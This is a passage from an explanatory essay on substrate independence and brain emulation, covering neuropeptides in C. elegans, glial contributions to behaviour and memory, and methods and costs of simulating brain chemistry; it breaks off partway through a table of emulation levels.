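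Researchers already simulate modulators in much this way. The 2025 pyloric model gives every neuron a current that represents modulation, alongside its sodium, calcium and potassium currents. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate* (2026) describes a five-neuron model that produces a fast rhythm and a slow one, and modulation acts on the slow one.

The example also shows that precision matters more at some levels than at others. Any *m* from 0.7 to 1 soon brings both neurons to their maximum rate, so a large error within that range would hardly matter. But the activity fades at 0.59 and grows at 0.60, so a program that was off by 0.01 there would predict the opposite outcome. In a real circuit, noise would sometimes make the activity grow and sometimes make it fade, and the program would have to reproduce the probability of each.

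Simulating a real brain would take many more variables than this, because brains contain many modulators whose levels differ from place to place and whose effects combine. The extra variables make the program longer and slower, but a Turing machine could still run it.

### Signals missing from the worm's wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* is a good test of whether a wiring diagram can reveal what a nervous system does, because it is only about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and has had a published map of its synapses since 1986. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) mapped the likely routes of dopamine, serotonin and related molecules, along with some of the peptides. Most of these routes did not follow the wiring.

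Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, produced a much fuller map of the peptides. They started from laboratory tests of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations and kept 92 pairings of peptide gene and receptor gene in which the receptor responded to the peptide at realistic concentrations. Using data on which genes each neuron uses, they then counted two neurons as connected if one made a peptide and the other had a receptor for it, provided the peptide could plausibly travel between them.

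The researchers did not know how far peptides travel, so they compared four assumptions. The strictest allowed signals only between neurons that touch. But of 23 receptors that each had a single known peptide, 21 were present in at least one neuron that touched no neuron making that peptide. The receptors in those neurons would be useless unless peptides could travel further. The researchers therefore concentrated on two intermediate assumptions. One was that peptides travel within a bundle of nerve fibres. The other was that they travel within a region such as the head, a distance of about 50 micrometres according to *A gene expression atlas of a juvenile nervous system* (2025).

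Even with the shorter range, peptides could link more than a third of all possible pairs of neurons, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only about 5% of the pairs with a peptide link also had a chemical synapse. Some links involved many molecules, and one type of neuron that helps control backward movement shared 18 different peptide-receptor pairings with an oxygen-sensing neuron. The worm dies without its two CAN neurons, which have many peptide links but no chemical synapses.

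The peptide map shows which signals are possible, but not which ones the worm uses. Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured signals directly for *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons fired in response to light and glowed when active. In 113 worms, they switched on one neuron at a time for up to half a second and watched the others for 30 seconds. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310.

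They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram and standard assumptions about how neurons work. The predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Adjusting the strength of each connection to fit the data helped, but the match was still poor.

Signalling outside synapses explained part of the mismatch between the wiring diagram and the neurons' responses. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing the packets that contain peptides and molecules such as dopamine. These worms had fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring diagram better. One neuron, RID, has few and weak outgoing synapses, but it evoked strong responses in three types of neuron that would not be expected to respond based on the wiring. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. Fifty-three pairs of neurons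 seemed to communicate only outside synapses, about as quickly as other pairs did and sometimes in less than a second.

That speed probably depends on the worm's size, because diffusion takes much longer over longer distances. Randi and colleagues note that peptides may be slower or weaker in larger brains. Their worms were also immobilised, and the engineered strain was much less active than normal, so its signals may differ from those of a healthy worm.

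Later work from the same laboratory found a larger role for the wiring. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues built a model that could send signals only along known synapses, and set the strength of each connection using some of the recordings. In worms whose recordings had not been used to build the model, it predicted responses 92% as well as the responses in one set of worms predicted those in another. Scrambling the wiring made its predictions much worse, and adding connections absent from the wiring diagram did not improve them. Leifer told The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025) that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

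Peptides are therefore unlikely to carry most of the worm's fast signals, but an emulation might still need them. The model learned its connection strengths from recordings, so those strengths may already include the average effect of whatever modulators were present, and they might be wrong for a hungry or sleeping worm. Creamer told The Transmitter that signalling outside synapses may be very important for particular connections, and that differences between worms could hide some of its effect.

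Peptides may matter most for slower jobs. *Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling* (Sunil, Benali and Moutuou, 2026) compared the peptide map with a calculation of how signals could spread through the synapses. Of 54,035 possible peptide links, 5,254 followed routes that depended on the detailed wiring, mostly in circuits for movement. Another 42,022 overlapped with synaptic routes that hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the wiring, and these involved neurons that regulate states such as sleep and arousal. The remaining 6,759 had no synaptic counterpart, and their best-connected neurons included CAN and others that keep the worm fed and alive. Synaptic routes with no peptide link were rich in neurons for fast sensing and movement. The researchers inferred these roles from the neurons' known functions and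 did not test them by blocking the links.

### When the molecule is part of the computation

The chemistry described so far gives a program more to track, but all of it can be calculated. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters*, a talk at a 2026 philosophy conference, raised a stronger objection. It argues that some transmitters are themselves vehicles in Piccinini's sense, the physical states that a computing system processes. Piccinini's example was spikes, but nobody has shown that they are the only vehicles in the brain.

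The talk's abstract gives three conclusions that might follow:

1. The operations that involve these transmitters are not computations, so the computational theory of mind explains less than its supporters hoped.
2. The brain does not literally perform the kind of computation that existing mathematical theories describe, which suggests that we should not think of it as a computing system.
3. Some of the brain's computations are not medium independent, in which case the idea of medium independence may not be much use in neuroscience.

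Neither of the first two would refute step 2 of the argument for substrate independence, because step 2 does not require the brain to compute. They would be harder to reconcile with computational functionalism, since the brain might produce a mind partly by doing something other than computing. The third could threaten substrate independence itself, because if a mental process needs a particular molecule, a system without that molecule could not have that process.

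There is a good case that chemicals carry information in the way the objection requires. In the worm, one neuron's peptides can trigger activity in another within a second, even where no synapse connects the two. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the mixture of peptides a neuron releases may identify it, like a bar code. Peptides might also support something like memory. *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris* (De La Cruz Rothenfusser, Yáñez-Guerra and colleagues, 2026) identified 61 likely peptides and 65 likely receptors in *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish. In a simplified simulation, the resulting network could settle into stable patterns of activity, as some artificial memory networks do. The researchers predicted by computer which peptides bind to which receptors, so the real network may differ.

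But even if a transmitter is a vehicle, something else might be able to do its job, just as a key doesn't have to be brass to open a lock that responds only to the heights of its cuts. If peptides serve as labels, another system could use different labels, as long as it kept them distinct and each had the right effect on the right cells.

Some biological evidence supports this reply. Receptors respond to any molecule that fits them well enough. Pilocarpine, a plant chemical that lobsters don't make, starts slow bursts in an isolated PD neuron by activating its receptors for acetylcholine. This shows only that one chemical can replace another, but experimenters have also replaced chemicals with a computer. In 1993 a group that included Marder and the theorist Larry Abbott described the dynamic clamp, a technique in which a computer reads a neuron's voltage, calculates the current that a transmitter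 would have caused, and injects it through an electrode. They used it to imitate the electrical effect of GABA on crab neurons without the molecule itself.

The dynamic clamp reproduces effects on the membrane but not the reactions inside the cell. Dopamine also changes enzyme activity and gene expression, and a replacement would have to reproduce every such change that matters to the brain's functions. Parra (2025) argues in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* that artificial neurons can never be equivalent to real ones, citing a longer list of overlooked processes, from electric fields to quantum effects. Mitchell Porter, who also doubts that consciousness is computation, replied in a comment that such processes only require the simulation to be "a little more fine-grained".

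Parra answered that "a little more" understated how much more was needed, which is a reasonable objection about how much an emulation would require. Parra also argued that if consciousness is a kind of substance, no emulation that leaves out the finer levels of detail will have it. That may be so, but the argument assumes that consciousness depends on material, which is the point in dispute. The experiments on transmitters do not support that assumption, because they measure what the molecules do.

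## What glial cells contribute to what the brain does

Many glia have receptors for the molecules that neurons use to signal. If glia only keep neurons alive, a program could leave out most glia, because simulated neurons need no food or cleaning. But if some signals have to pass through glia before they affect behaviour, a program without glia would get that behaviour wrong.

So it matters what kind of contribution each experiment reveals. Glia support neurons when they keep them supplied and their surroundings stable. They modulate neurons when they change how neurons respond to signals. A glial signal is required for a behaviour if blocking it alone prevents the behaviour. The same signal can both modulate neurons and be required for a behaviour.

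### What each type of cell does

Astrocytes clear much of the glutamate and potassium that neurons release. According to the review *ASTROGLIA*, nearby astrocytes absorb glutamate within milliseconds of its release at a synapse, convert it to a related molecule called glutamine, and pass that back to neurons, which reuse it. Astrocytes also absorb the potassium that leaves neurons with every spike. Potassium left outside would raise the neurons' resting voltage and make them fire too easily.

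Astrocytes respond to transmitters with a rise in calcium rather than by firing spikes, and much of that calcium comes from stores inside the cell. The review *Calcium signaling in astrocytes and gliotransmitter release* points out that this happens whether the transmitter normally excites neurons or inhibits them. The rise can stay within one fine branch of the astrocyte, fill the whole cell or spread to its neighbours. Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026) explains that a single human astrocyte can reach up to 2 million synapses and that waves of calcium take seconds to minutes to spread.

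Astrocytes can also influence neurons by releasing ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Enzymes outside the cell turn ATP into adenosine, which often reduces the amount of transmitter that synapses release. Another molecule, D-serine, helps glutamate open the NMDA receptor, a channel that triggers many of the lasting changes in synapses during learning. Both astrocytes and neurons make D-serine, and researchers disagree about which cells supply most of it.

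Oligodendrocytes affect how quickly spikes travel by wrapping axons in a sheath called myelin. The sheath has small gaps, and the axon renews the spike only at these gaps. A thin bare axon carries spikes at about 1 metre per second, while one with myelin can easily be ten times faster. Over 5 centimetres, a tenfold increase in speed cuts the delay from 50 milliseconds to 5. A neuron may fire only if two spikes reach it within a few milliseconds of each other, so changing the myelin on one axon can change whether the neuron fires.

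New myelin also seems to matter for learning. In 2014 Ian McKenzie and colleagues prevented adult mice from making new oligodendrocytes. The mice were worse than normal at learning to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs, but mice that had learned the skill beforehand could still do it.

Microglia can remove synapses. Their branches move constantly, and in the mouse cortex they touch a given synapse about once an hour, for roughly five minutes. During development, immune proteins mark some synapses, often the less active ones, and microglia engulf and digest them. It is less clear how much the brain depends on this, since researchers have found mostly normal synapses in mice bred without microglia.

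These processes happen at very different speeds, and the figures are only approximate:

| Cell | What it does | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Astrocyte | Absorbs glutamate | Milliseconds |
| Astrocyte | Absorbs potassium | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Astrocyte | Responds with calcium | Under a second to minutes |
| Astrocyte | Affects synapses through ATP and adenosine | Seconds to minutes |
| Oligodendrocyte | Changes the delay along an axon | Days to weeks |
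| Microglia | Remove a synapse | Hours to days |

A program could represent absorption as a rate, myelin as a delay for each axon, and the loss of a synapse as a deleted connection. The calcium signals need more explanation because they might carry information of their own.

### Fish that give up

The clearest evidence that a behaviour depends on glia comes from zebrafish larvae. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues held larvae in gel with their tails free and projected a moving pattern beneath them, which made each fish swim to keep its place. Normally the pattern responded to the fish's tail movements. When the researchers stopped it from responding, swimming no longer appeared to move the fish. The fish swam harder, typically gave up after about 20 seconds, and tried again a little later.

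As the fish's failed attempts mounted, calcium built up in their radial astroglia, which resemble the astrocytes of mammals. When the team disabled these cells with a laser, the fish kept swimming. Janelia's *Frustrated Fish Give Up Thanks to Glia, Not Just Neurons* reports that fish with overactive cells spent more than half their time passive, while normal fish rarely paused.

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, worked out how the glia stop the fish. ("Norepinephrine" is the American name for noradrenaline.)

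1. When swimming fails, neurons in the hindbrain release noradrenaline, which quickly makes the fish swim harder.
2. Noradrenaline also binds to receptors on the astroglia, and their calcium rises.
3. The astroglia release ATP, which enzymes outside the cells turn into adenosine.
4. Adenosine activates neurons that suppress swimming.

The researchers blocked the slow effect without blocking the fast one. A drug against one type of noradrenaline receptor, which the astroglia need for their calcium response, made 14 fish give up much less than 16 untreated fish, though the treated fish still swam harder at first. A drug against another type weakened the initial burst of effort in 15 fish but did not significantly change how much they gave up. Blocking an enzyme that makes adenosine also reduced giving up.

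Drugs can affect many types of cell, so Chen and colleagues also bred fish with an extra calcium pump only in their astroglia. These fish released less ATP and stayed passive for less time. In another test, activating the astroglia raised ATP even when the neurons were silent. Fish therefore need the glial signal to give up normally, but it may not be the only route to giving up, because caffeine left some of the activity in the swim-suppressing neurons.

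A program can imitate this sort of counting with one extra variable. Suppose a variable *c* starts at 0, loses a tenth of its value before each attempt to swim, and gains 1 if the attempt fails. The fish gives up when *c* exceeds 6. If every attempt fails, *c* after *n* attempts is 10 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>), which is 5.7 after eight attempts and 6.1 after nine, so the fish gives up after the ninth. If every second attempt succeeds, *c* never rises above 5.3 and the fish keeps going. These numbers are invented, but they show why a record of which neurons are firing now might not be enough to predict what the fish will do next without also knowing whether its glia have registered two failures or eight.

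### Noradrenaline in mice and flies

*Science* published the fish study in May 2025 alongside two others on noradrenaline and astrocytes. One of them, *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), studied slices of mouse hippocampus. Noradrenaline weakens synapses there by making them less likely to release transmitter, and neuroscientists had long assumed it acted directly on the neurons.

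The team used viruses to delete the relevant noradrenaline receptor from one type of cell at a time. Deleting it from neurons did not change noradrenaline's effect, but deleting it from astrocytes abolished the effect. Blocking adenosine receptors or adding an enzyme that destroys adenosine also abolished it. As in the fish, noradrenaline seems to act on astrocytes, which then signal to neurons through adenosine.

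A possible weakness is that the viruses didn't delete every copy of the gene. In infected cells, the amount of intact gene fell by only 46% in neurons and 37% in astrocytes. The result would mean little if the deletion had failed only in neurons, but this is less likely because the smaller measured loss in astrocytes was enough to abolish the effect.

It is less clear whether astrocytes account for all of the effect. When the researchers suppressed the astrocytes' calcium response instead, about a fifth of the effect remained. They attributed this to incomplete suppression, but allowed that 20–30% of the effect might come from noradrenaline acting on neurons. In the abstract of the version in *Science*, they are more confident and call the effect "completely independent" of the receptors on neurons. Either way, the experiment is strong evidence that astrocytes modulate one kind of synapse.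 It can't show that a behaviour requires the signal, because a slice of brain has no behaviour.

In *Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* (2024), Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues removed the nervous systems of fly larvae, silenced the neurons and added one transmitter at a time. The astrocytes didn't respond to dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine or GABA. But about three minutes after the researchers added tyramine, a fly counterpart of noradrenaline, they responded to all four.

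For dopamine, the reason was that astrocytes normally pull their dopamine receptors inside the cell, and tyramine lets more of them stay on the surface. Having more receptors on the surface can reverse dopamine's effect on a circuit. Dopamine normally made the larva's dopamine neurons less active, but after a drug kept the receptors on the astrocytes' surface, dopamine made those neurons much more active. This increase did not occur when the astrocytes lacked the receptor. A program that stored the level of dopamine and the state of every neuron, but not the state of the astrocytes, could therefore be wrong about whether dopamine would raise or lower the neurons' activity.

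The effect on behaviour was more modest. Larvae whose astrocytes had fewer dopamine receptors crawled normally but took longer to turn over when rolled onto their backs. They still managed it, so the astrocytes' response to dopamine modulates this behaviour but isn't required for it. Guttenplan and colleagues also found that noradrenaline made rat astrocytes in a dish respond to doses of dopamine that were previously too weak, so the mechanism may exist in mammals.

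Results from living mice are similarly mixed. *Norepinephrine links astrocytic activity to regulation of cortical state* reports that deleting a noradrenaline receptor from astrocytes in the visual cortex increased the neurons' activity during arousal and made it less synchronised. But in *Ethanol abolishes vigilance-dependent astroglia network activation in mice*, abolishing the calcium response that astroglia normally show when a mouse is alert did not impair its motor coordination. So not every behaviour depends on this signal, even though it can spread through most of the brain's astrocytes.

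Astrocytes might also link the brain to the immune system. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior* describes a study in which researchers restrained mice for six hours a day over 18 days. The mice later froze more during fear tests. Blocking immune cells that had gathered around the brain reduced the freezing and restored the activity of a gene in what seemed to be astrocytes. Anonymous critics have questioned whether the cells were astrocytes, though the lead researcher says several methods confirmed that they were.

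### Do astrocytes release transmitters in normal life?

For decades neuroscientists have argued about gliotransmission, the release of signalling molecules by glia. Nearly all agree that astrocytes can release such molecules under some conditions, but they disagree about whether astrocytes do so in healthy animals, in response to natural signals, and in amounts that matter.

The case for release began with experiments that raised calcium in astrocytes artificially and then detected a response in nearby neurons. The review *Human astrocytes* describes some human evidence, from experiments on brain tissue that surgeons had removed from people with epilepsy. Adding ATP raised calcium in the astrocytes and produced more frequent slow currents in neurons, of the kind glutamate causes. But this tissue came from diseased brains, and ATP can also act on neurons directly.

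To activate astrocytes alone, sceptics gave mouse astrocytes a foreign receptor that no molecule in the brain activates. Triggering it raised the astrocytes' calcium but didn't noticeably change excitatory synapses. In other experiments, they deleted a protein that astrocytes need for most of their calcium signals, and the synapses again worked normally. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes*, a review that describes both results, suggests that the method of stimulation may explain the conflict. Releasing calcium inside astrocytes with light made them release glutamate, but activating several of their receptors did not.

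That explanation helps the sceptics, because if release happens only when an experimenter forces up calcium, it may never happen naturally. Lim, Ye and Paukert (2021), in *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function*, note that some of the most compelling effects on behaviour came from experiments that altered calcium with light or engineered receptors.

But the negative results aren't decisive either. Deleting the calcium protein leaves some signals in the astrocytes' fine branches, where they meet synapses. *Astrocytes at the heart of sleep* attributes glutamate release to a subpopulation of astrocytes with the machinery to load glutamate into packets, and an experiment on typical astrocytes could easily miss these cells. Guttenplan and colleagues suggest that an astrocyte's recent exposure to noradrenaline might also explain why laboratories disagree about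 what astrocytes respond to.

The fish study is the best answer so far to the objection about natural conditions, because the trigger was the fish's own failed swimming. ATP rose just after calcium rose in the astroglia, and calcium in the neurons did not reliably predict the rise in ATP. This is strong evidence that astroglia release ATP naturally, at least in zebrafish larvae. It provides little evidence about glutamate or D-serine, so the sceptics could still be right about those. Whether glia release these transmitters naturally will affect what an emulation has to include, but probably not whether a program can simulate the process.

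### Glia in learning and memory

In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues asked whether human glia would change how a mouse learns. They injected human glial progenitors, cells that can develop into glia, into the forebrains of newborn mice with weak immune systems. The cells spread widely, and many became astrocytes that kept their human size and shape. The review *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models* reports that these astrocytes joined the mouse astrocytes' network and contacted more synapses than mouse astrocytes do. Their calcium signals also travelled faster, about three times as fast according to the commentary *Future think*.

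The mice had stronger synaptic transmission, showed more long-term potentiation (a lasting increase in synaptic strength after intense activity) and learned faster in several tests, including a maze and fear conditioning. Mice that received mouse progenitors instead did not improve, so neither the surgery nor simply having extra cells can explain the result.

This shows that glia modulate learning, but not how. The human cells might have sent better signals or just provided better support. Such grafts also aren't always mostly astrocytes. In a later study, *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, the human cells mainly became precursors of oligodendrocytes, and the researchers urge caution in interpreting these transplants. Still, Han's result is a reason to be careful about replacing glia with something else, because the mice learned differently with human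 astrocytes even though human and mouse astrocytes do the same general job.

Support from glia can also be necessary for memory. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* explains that astrocytes in the hippocampus release lactate when noradrenaline reaches them, and that neurons use this lactate as fuel while forming memories. In 2011 Akinobu Suzuki and colleagues reduced the export of lactate from astrocytes in rats. The rats formed no lasting memory of a place where they had received a shock unless the researchers supplied lactate. Simulated neurons with unlimited fuel might therefore form lasting memories of things that a drowsy rat would have forgotten.

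Newer experiments suggest that particular astrocytes take part in particular memories. In 2024 Michael Williamson, Benjamin Deneen and colleagues labelled the astrocytes in the mouse hippocampus that became active when the mice learned to fear a cage. Activating the same astrocytes later made the mice freeze in a harmless cage. Removing a gene-regulating protein from these astrocytes impaired recall, so the cells seem to be needed for normal remembering. In 2025 Jun Nagai's group in Japan reported that some astrocytes in mice made more noradrenaline receptors in the days after a frightening experience. The extra receptors primed these astrocytes to respond when the mice recalled the experience, and interfering with the astrocytes made the memory less stable.

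Astrocytes might store memories, or they might reactivate or strengthen the neurons that do. Either role could make them necessary for remembering and sufficient to trigger it, so these results don't show which one they play.

### A model of memory in astrocytes

Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023), in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, worked out how an astrocyte could store memories itself. Their model describes *N* neurons, the synapses between them, and one astrocyte with a branch around each synapse. Leaving out constant inputs, it has three equations:

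- **Neurons:** *τ*<sub>n</sub> *dx<sub>i</sub>*/*dt* = −*λx<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *g*(*s<sub>ij</sub>*) *φ*(*x<sub>j</sub>*)
- **Synapses:** *τ*<sub>s</sub> *ds<sub>ij</sub>*/*dt* = −*αs<sub>ij</sub>* + *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *x<sub>j</sub>*, *p<sub>ij</sub>*)
- **Astrocyte branches:** *τ*<sub>p</sub> *dp<sub>ij</sub>*/*dt* = −*γp<sub>ij</sub>* + Σ<sub>*k*,*l*</sub> *T<sub>ijkl</sub>* *ψ*(*p<sub>kl</sub>*) + *κ*(*s<sub>ij</sub>*)

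Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the voltage of neuron *i*, *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the state of the synapse between neurons *i* and *j*, and *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the calcium in the branch around that synapse. The first term on the right of each equation makes the quantity fade, and each *τ* sets how fast the quantity changes. A neuron responds to the firing of other neurons, weighted by the synapses between them. A synapse responds to its two neurons and to the calcium around it, and that calcium responds to the synapse and to calcium from other branches.

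The network stores its memories in *T*. Each number *T<sub>ijkl</sub>* sets how strongly calcium around one synapse affects calcium around another. Choosing these numbers to fit a set of patterns makes the network settle into the stored pattern closest to its starting state, so it can recover a whole memory from part of it.

To see how the astrocyte helps, suppose that each memory is a pattern of 100 neurons, each on or off, and that the network's current state matches memory A at 80 neurons and memory B at 60. Each memory's score is its matches minus its mismatches, so A scores 60 and B scores 20. In a standard memory network, called a Hopfield network, each memory pulls on the neurons in proportion to its score, so A pulls three times as hard as B. In the astrocyte model, the pull is proportional to the cube of the score, so A pulls 27 times as hard. As a result, similar memories interfere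 much less, and the network can hold more of them.

The number of memories a Hopfield network of *N* neurons can store grows in proportion to *N*, compared with *N*<sup>3</sup> in the astrocyte model. The astrocyte model also has more parts, with about *N*<sup>2</sup> synapses and *N*<sup>2</sup> branches, but the number of memories per part still grows in proportion to *N*. In an earlier proposal for building such a memory from neurons alone, the number of memories per part stayed constant.

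Kozachkov and colleagues estimate that storing *K* memories with *N* neurons requires each astrocyte branch to have about *K*/*N* links to other branches. With 1,000 neurons and a billion memories, each of a million branches would need a million links, or a trillion in total. A billion memories of 1,000 bits each also come to a trillion bits, so each link stores about one bit, roughly as much as a connection in a Hopfield network. The gain in capacity therefore comes from the astrocyte making room for many more links.

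Nobody knows whether real astrocytes have anything like this many separate links. It seems doubtful, because calcium that spreads from one branch to a distant one would also affect the branches in between. Kozachkov and colleagues acknowledge that experiments will have to determine how much the branches communicate. They also propose testing the model by stopping calcium from spreading inside astrocytes, which should badly impair recall if the model is right.

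They did show that the mathematics works. In one simulation, the network stored 25 small photographs and recovered the four they tested. In another, they trained a version without the original equations' symmetries, which real cells probably lack. It filled in pictures with about 40% of the pixels hidden.

If the model is right, a scan that recorded every neuron and synapse but nothing inside the astrocytes could miss most of a person's memories. But the model is itself a computer program, with public code, so it can't show that brains do more than computers can. Other programs simulate astrocytes in more detail. For example, *Dopamine facilitates the response to glutamatergic inputs in astrocyte cell models* (Bezerra and Roque, 2024) simulated astrocytes of three shapes. In one of these shapes, dopamine reduced how often glutamate had to arrive to set off a calcium signal.

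### Which step do glia affect?

Glia mainly affect step 2 of the argument for substrate independence, which says that a Turing machine can follow the brain's processes as closely as the brain's functions require. They make this harder because a program would have to track astrocytes' calcium and receptors as well as the state of the neurons. Quanta Magazine is right that models containing only neurons leave out an important layer of regulation.

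But none of these experiments has found a glial process that a program could not approximate well enough. Calcium and adenosine spread by diffusion, enzymes work at measurable rates, and receptors move between the inside and the surface of a cell. Scientists already write equations for processes like these. Most are much slower than a spike, though simulating them may still take a lot of computation because there are so many branches and synapses.

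Like the work on transmitters, the experiments don't settle step 4, which says that a mind depends only on the brain's functions. They measured calcium, synapses and behaviour, so they neither show nor rule out that living astrocytes contribute something else to experience.

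## Simulating the brain's chemistry: methods, level of detail and cost

Programs can already simulate transmitters, modulators and the calcium in astrocytes. Some store one average concentration for a whole region, and others follow individual molecules. The finer methods are more accurate where there are few molecules, but they can take a hundred thousand times as much computation. Whether anyone could emulate a brain therefore depends on how coarse a simulation can be and still reproduce the brain's behaviour.

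### Three ways to program a reaction

Suppose that a transmitter binds to a receptor and later comes loose. The simplest way to program this is a rate equation, which treats amounts as concentrations that change smoothly. If *T* is the concentration of free transmitter, *R* of free receptors and *B* of bound receptors, then

*dB*/*dt* = *k*<sub>on</sub>*TR* − *k*<sub>off</sub>*B*

The binding rate is proportional to both *T* and *R*, because doubling either one doubles how often the molecules meet. The unbinding rate depends only on how many receptors are bound. Researchers measure the two rate constants in experiments, and a program solves the equation in small time steps.

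The equation assumes that the molecules are perfectly mixed. To let concentrations differ from place to place, programmers divide the tissue into small boxes and move some of each box's contents to its neighbours at every step. If a row of boxes starts with 100 units of transmitter, all in the middle one, and a tenth of each box's contents moves to each neighbour per step, the row holds 10, 80 and 10 units after one step, and 1, 16, 66, 16 and 1 after two.

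Narrower boxes make the simulation more accurate but need shorter steps, because the fraction of molecules that moves per step is *D*Δ*t*/Δ*x*², where *D* is the molecule's rate of diffusion, Δ*t* is the length of a step and Δ*x* is the width of a box. If *D* is 100 square micrometres per second, as for a peptide, and a tenth of the molecules move per step, boxes 1 micrometre wide need 1,000 steps per simulated second, and boxes 0.1 micrometres wide need 100,000. The same volume also holds 1,000 times as many of the narrower boxes. Simulating just one kind of molecule in a whole human brain would therefore take about 10<sup>18</sup> box updates per simulated second with the wider boxes and about 10<sup>23</sup> with the narrower ones.

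Rate equations become inaccurate when molecules are few. At rest, the tiny knob on a dendrite where a synapse ends may hold only about six free calcium ions, and a smoothly changing concentration is a poor description of six ions. In 1977 the physicist Daniel Gillespie described a method that treats every reaction as a separate chance event:

1. Calculate how often each possible reaction would happen, given the current number of each molecule, and add these rates to get a total, *a*.
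2. Draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1, and move the clock forward by −ln(*u*)/*a*.
3. Draw a second random number to choose which reaction happens, with faster reactions proportionally more likely.
4. Update the numbers of molecules and start again.

For example, take three transmitter molecules and two receptors. Let each free molecule bind to each free receptor at a rate of 0.5 per millisecond, and let each bound pair separate at the same rate. With randomly chosen values of *u*, three steps might go like this:

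| Time (ms) | Free transmitter | Free receptors | Bound | Binding rate | Unbinding rate | *u* | Wait (ms) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.20 | Binding |
| 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Binding |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.30 | Unbinding |
| 1.30 | 2 | 1 | 1 | | | | | |

Only the middle step needs the second random number. Binding accounts for two thirds of the total rate at that step, so any number below 0.667 means binding. This run drew 0.40, which selects binding.

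Another run would go differently, but the long-run probabilities are fixed. Both receptors are free 1/13 of the time, one is bound 6/13 of the time, and both are bound 6/13 of the time, for an average of 1.38 bound receptors. The rate equation for the same molecules settles at 3 − √3, or 1.27, which is 8% too low. This error is always in the same direction, so noise does not cancel it. It shrinks as the number of molecules grows, and in 1972 the mathematician Thomas Kurtz proved that the two descriptions agree in the limit of very many molecules. Programmers can therefore use rate equations where molecules are plentiful and Gillespie's slower method only where they are scarce.

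### What reactions can compute

These methods show that a computer can imitate chemistry. Some theorists have also asked whether chemistry can imitate a computer.

In 2008 David Soloveichik, Matthew Cook, Erik Winfree and Jehoshua Bruck proved that a finite set of reactions in a well-mixed solution can compute anything a Turing machine can, with an arbitrarily small chance of error. The count of each kind of molecule stores a number. A reaction that makes a molecule adds 1, and a reaction that uses one up subtracts 1. Checking whether a number is zero is harder, because a missing molecule cannot trigger a reaction. They solved this by letting a molecule that represents the current step of the program react either with the molecule being counted or, much more slowly, with a "clock" molecule. If it reacts with the clock, the program continues as if the count were zero. This is occasionally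 wrong, but slowing the clock makes errors rarer.

The small chance of error is essential. *Optimal Information Encoding in Chemical Reaction Networks* (2023) notes that networks that must reach the right answer with certainty are much weaker. They cannot square a number, though they can double one, with a reaction that turns each X into two Ys, or find the smaller of two numbers, with a reaction that joins an A and a B into a C.

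Soloveichik and colleagues concluded from this contrast that a program can always determine whether such a network could reach a given state, but no program can determine in every case whether it is likely to. The chemicals don't solve an uncomputable problem by reacting, just as a computer doesn't solve the halting problem by being able to run any program.

In 2017 François Fages and three colleagues proved a similar result for networks that follow rate equations. With a fixed, finite set of kinds of molecule, such networks can compute any function of real numbers that a Turing machine can compute to any chosen accuracy. Mathematicians had already shown that certain differential equations, built only from addition and multiplication, have this power, and Fages and colleagues turned those equations into reactions. As *Rate-Independent Computation in Continuous Chemical Reaction Networks*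 (2021) points out, a reaction whose rate depends on two concentrations in effect multiplies them. Concentrations can't be negative, so each variable is represented by two kinds of molecule, and its value is the difference between their concentrations.

Neither theorem shows that a real cell is a universal computer. In the 2008 construction, storing an *n*-bit number can take 2<sup>*n*</sup> molecules. Ten billion molecules, roughly the number of protein molecules in a human cell, would store only a 33-bit number. The 2017 result needs concentrations of unlimited precision, but a cell contains a whole number of molecules, so its concentrations can't be that precise. Cells are also not well mixed, and nobody has found one that runs this kind of program.

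The theorems refute the idea that chemistry is too crude to compute, but they give it only the power of a Turing machine. A Turing machine can simulate both kinds of network as long as the reaction rates are computable numbers, and step 2 requires only that such a simulation be possible.

### How fine the detail has to be

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out eleven levels at which someone might simulate a brain. The three coarsest leave out individual neurons. Each of the others adds something to the one before:

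| Level | What the program adds |
|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | The spikes of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Membrane channels, ions and voltages in each part of a neuron, and the state of modulation |
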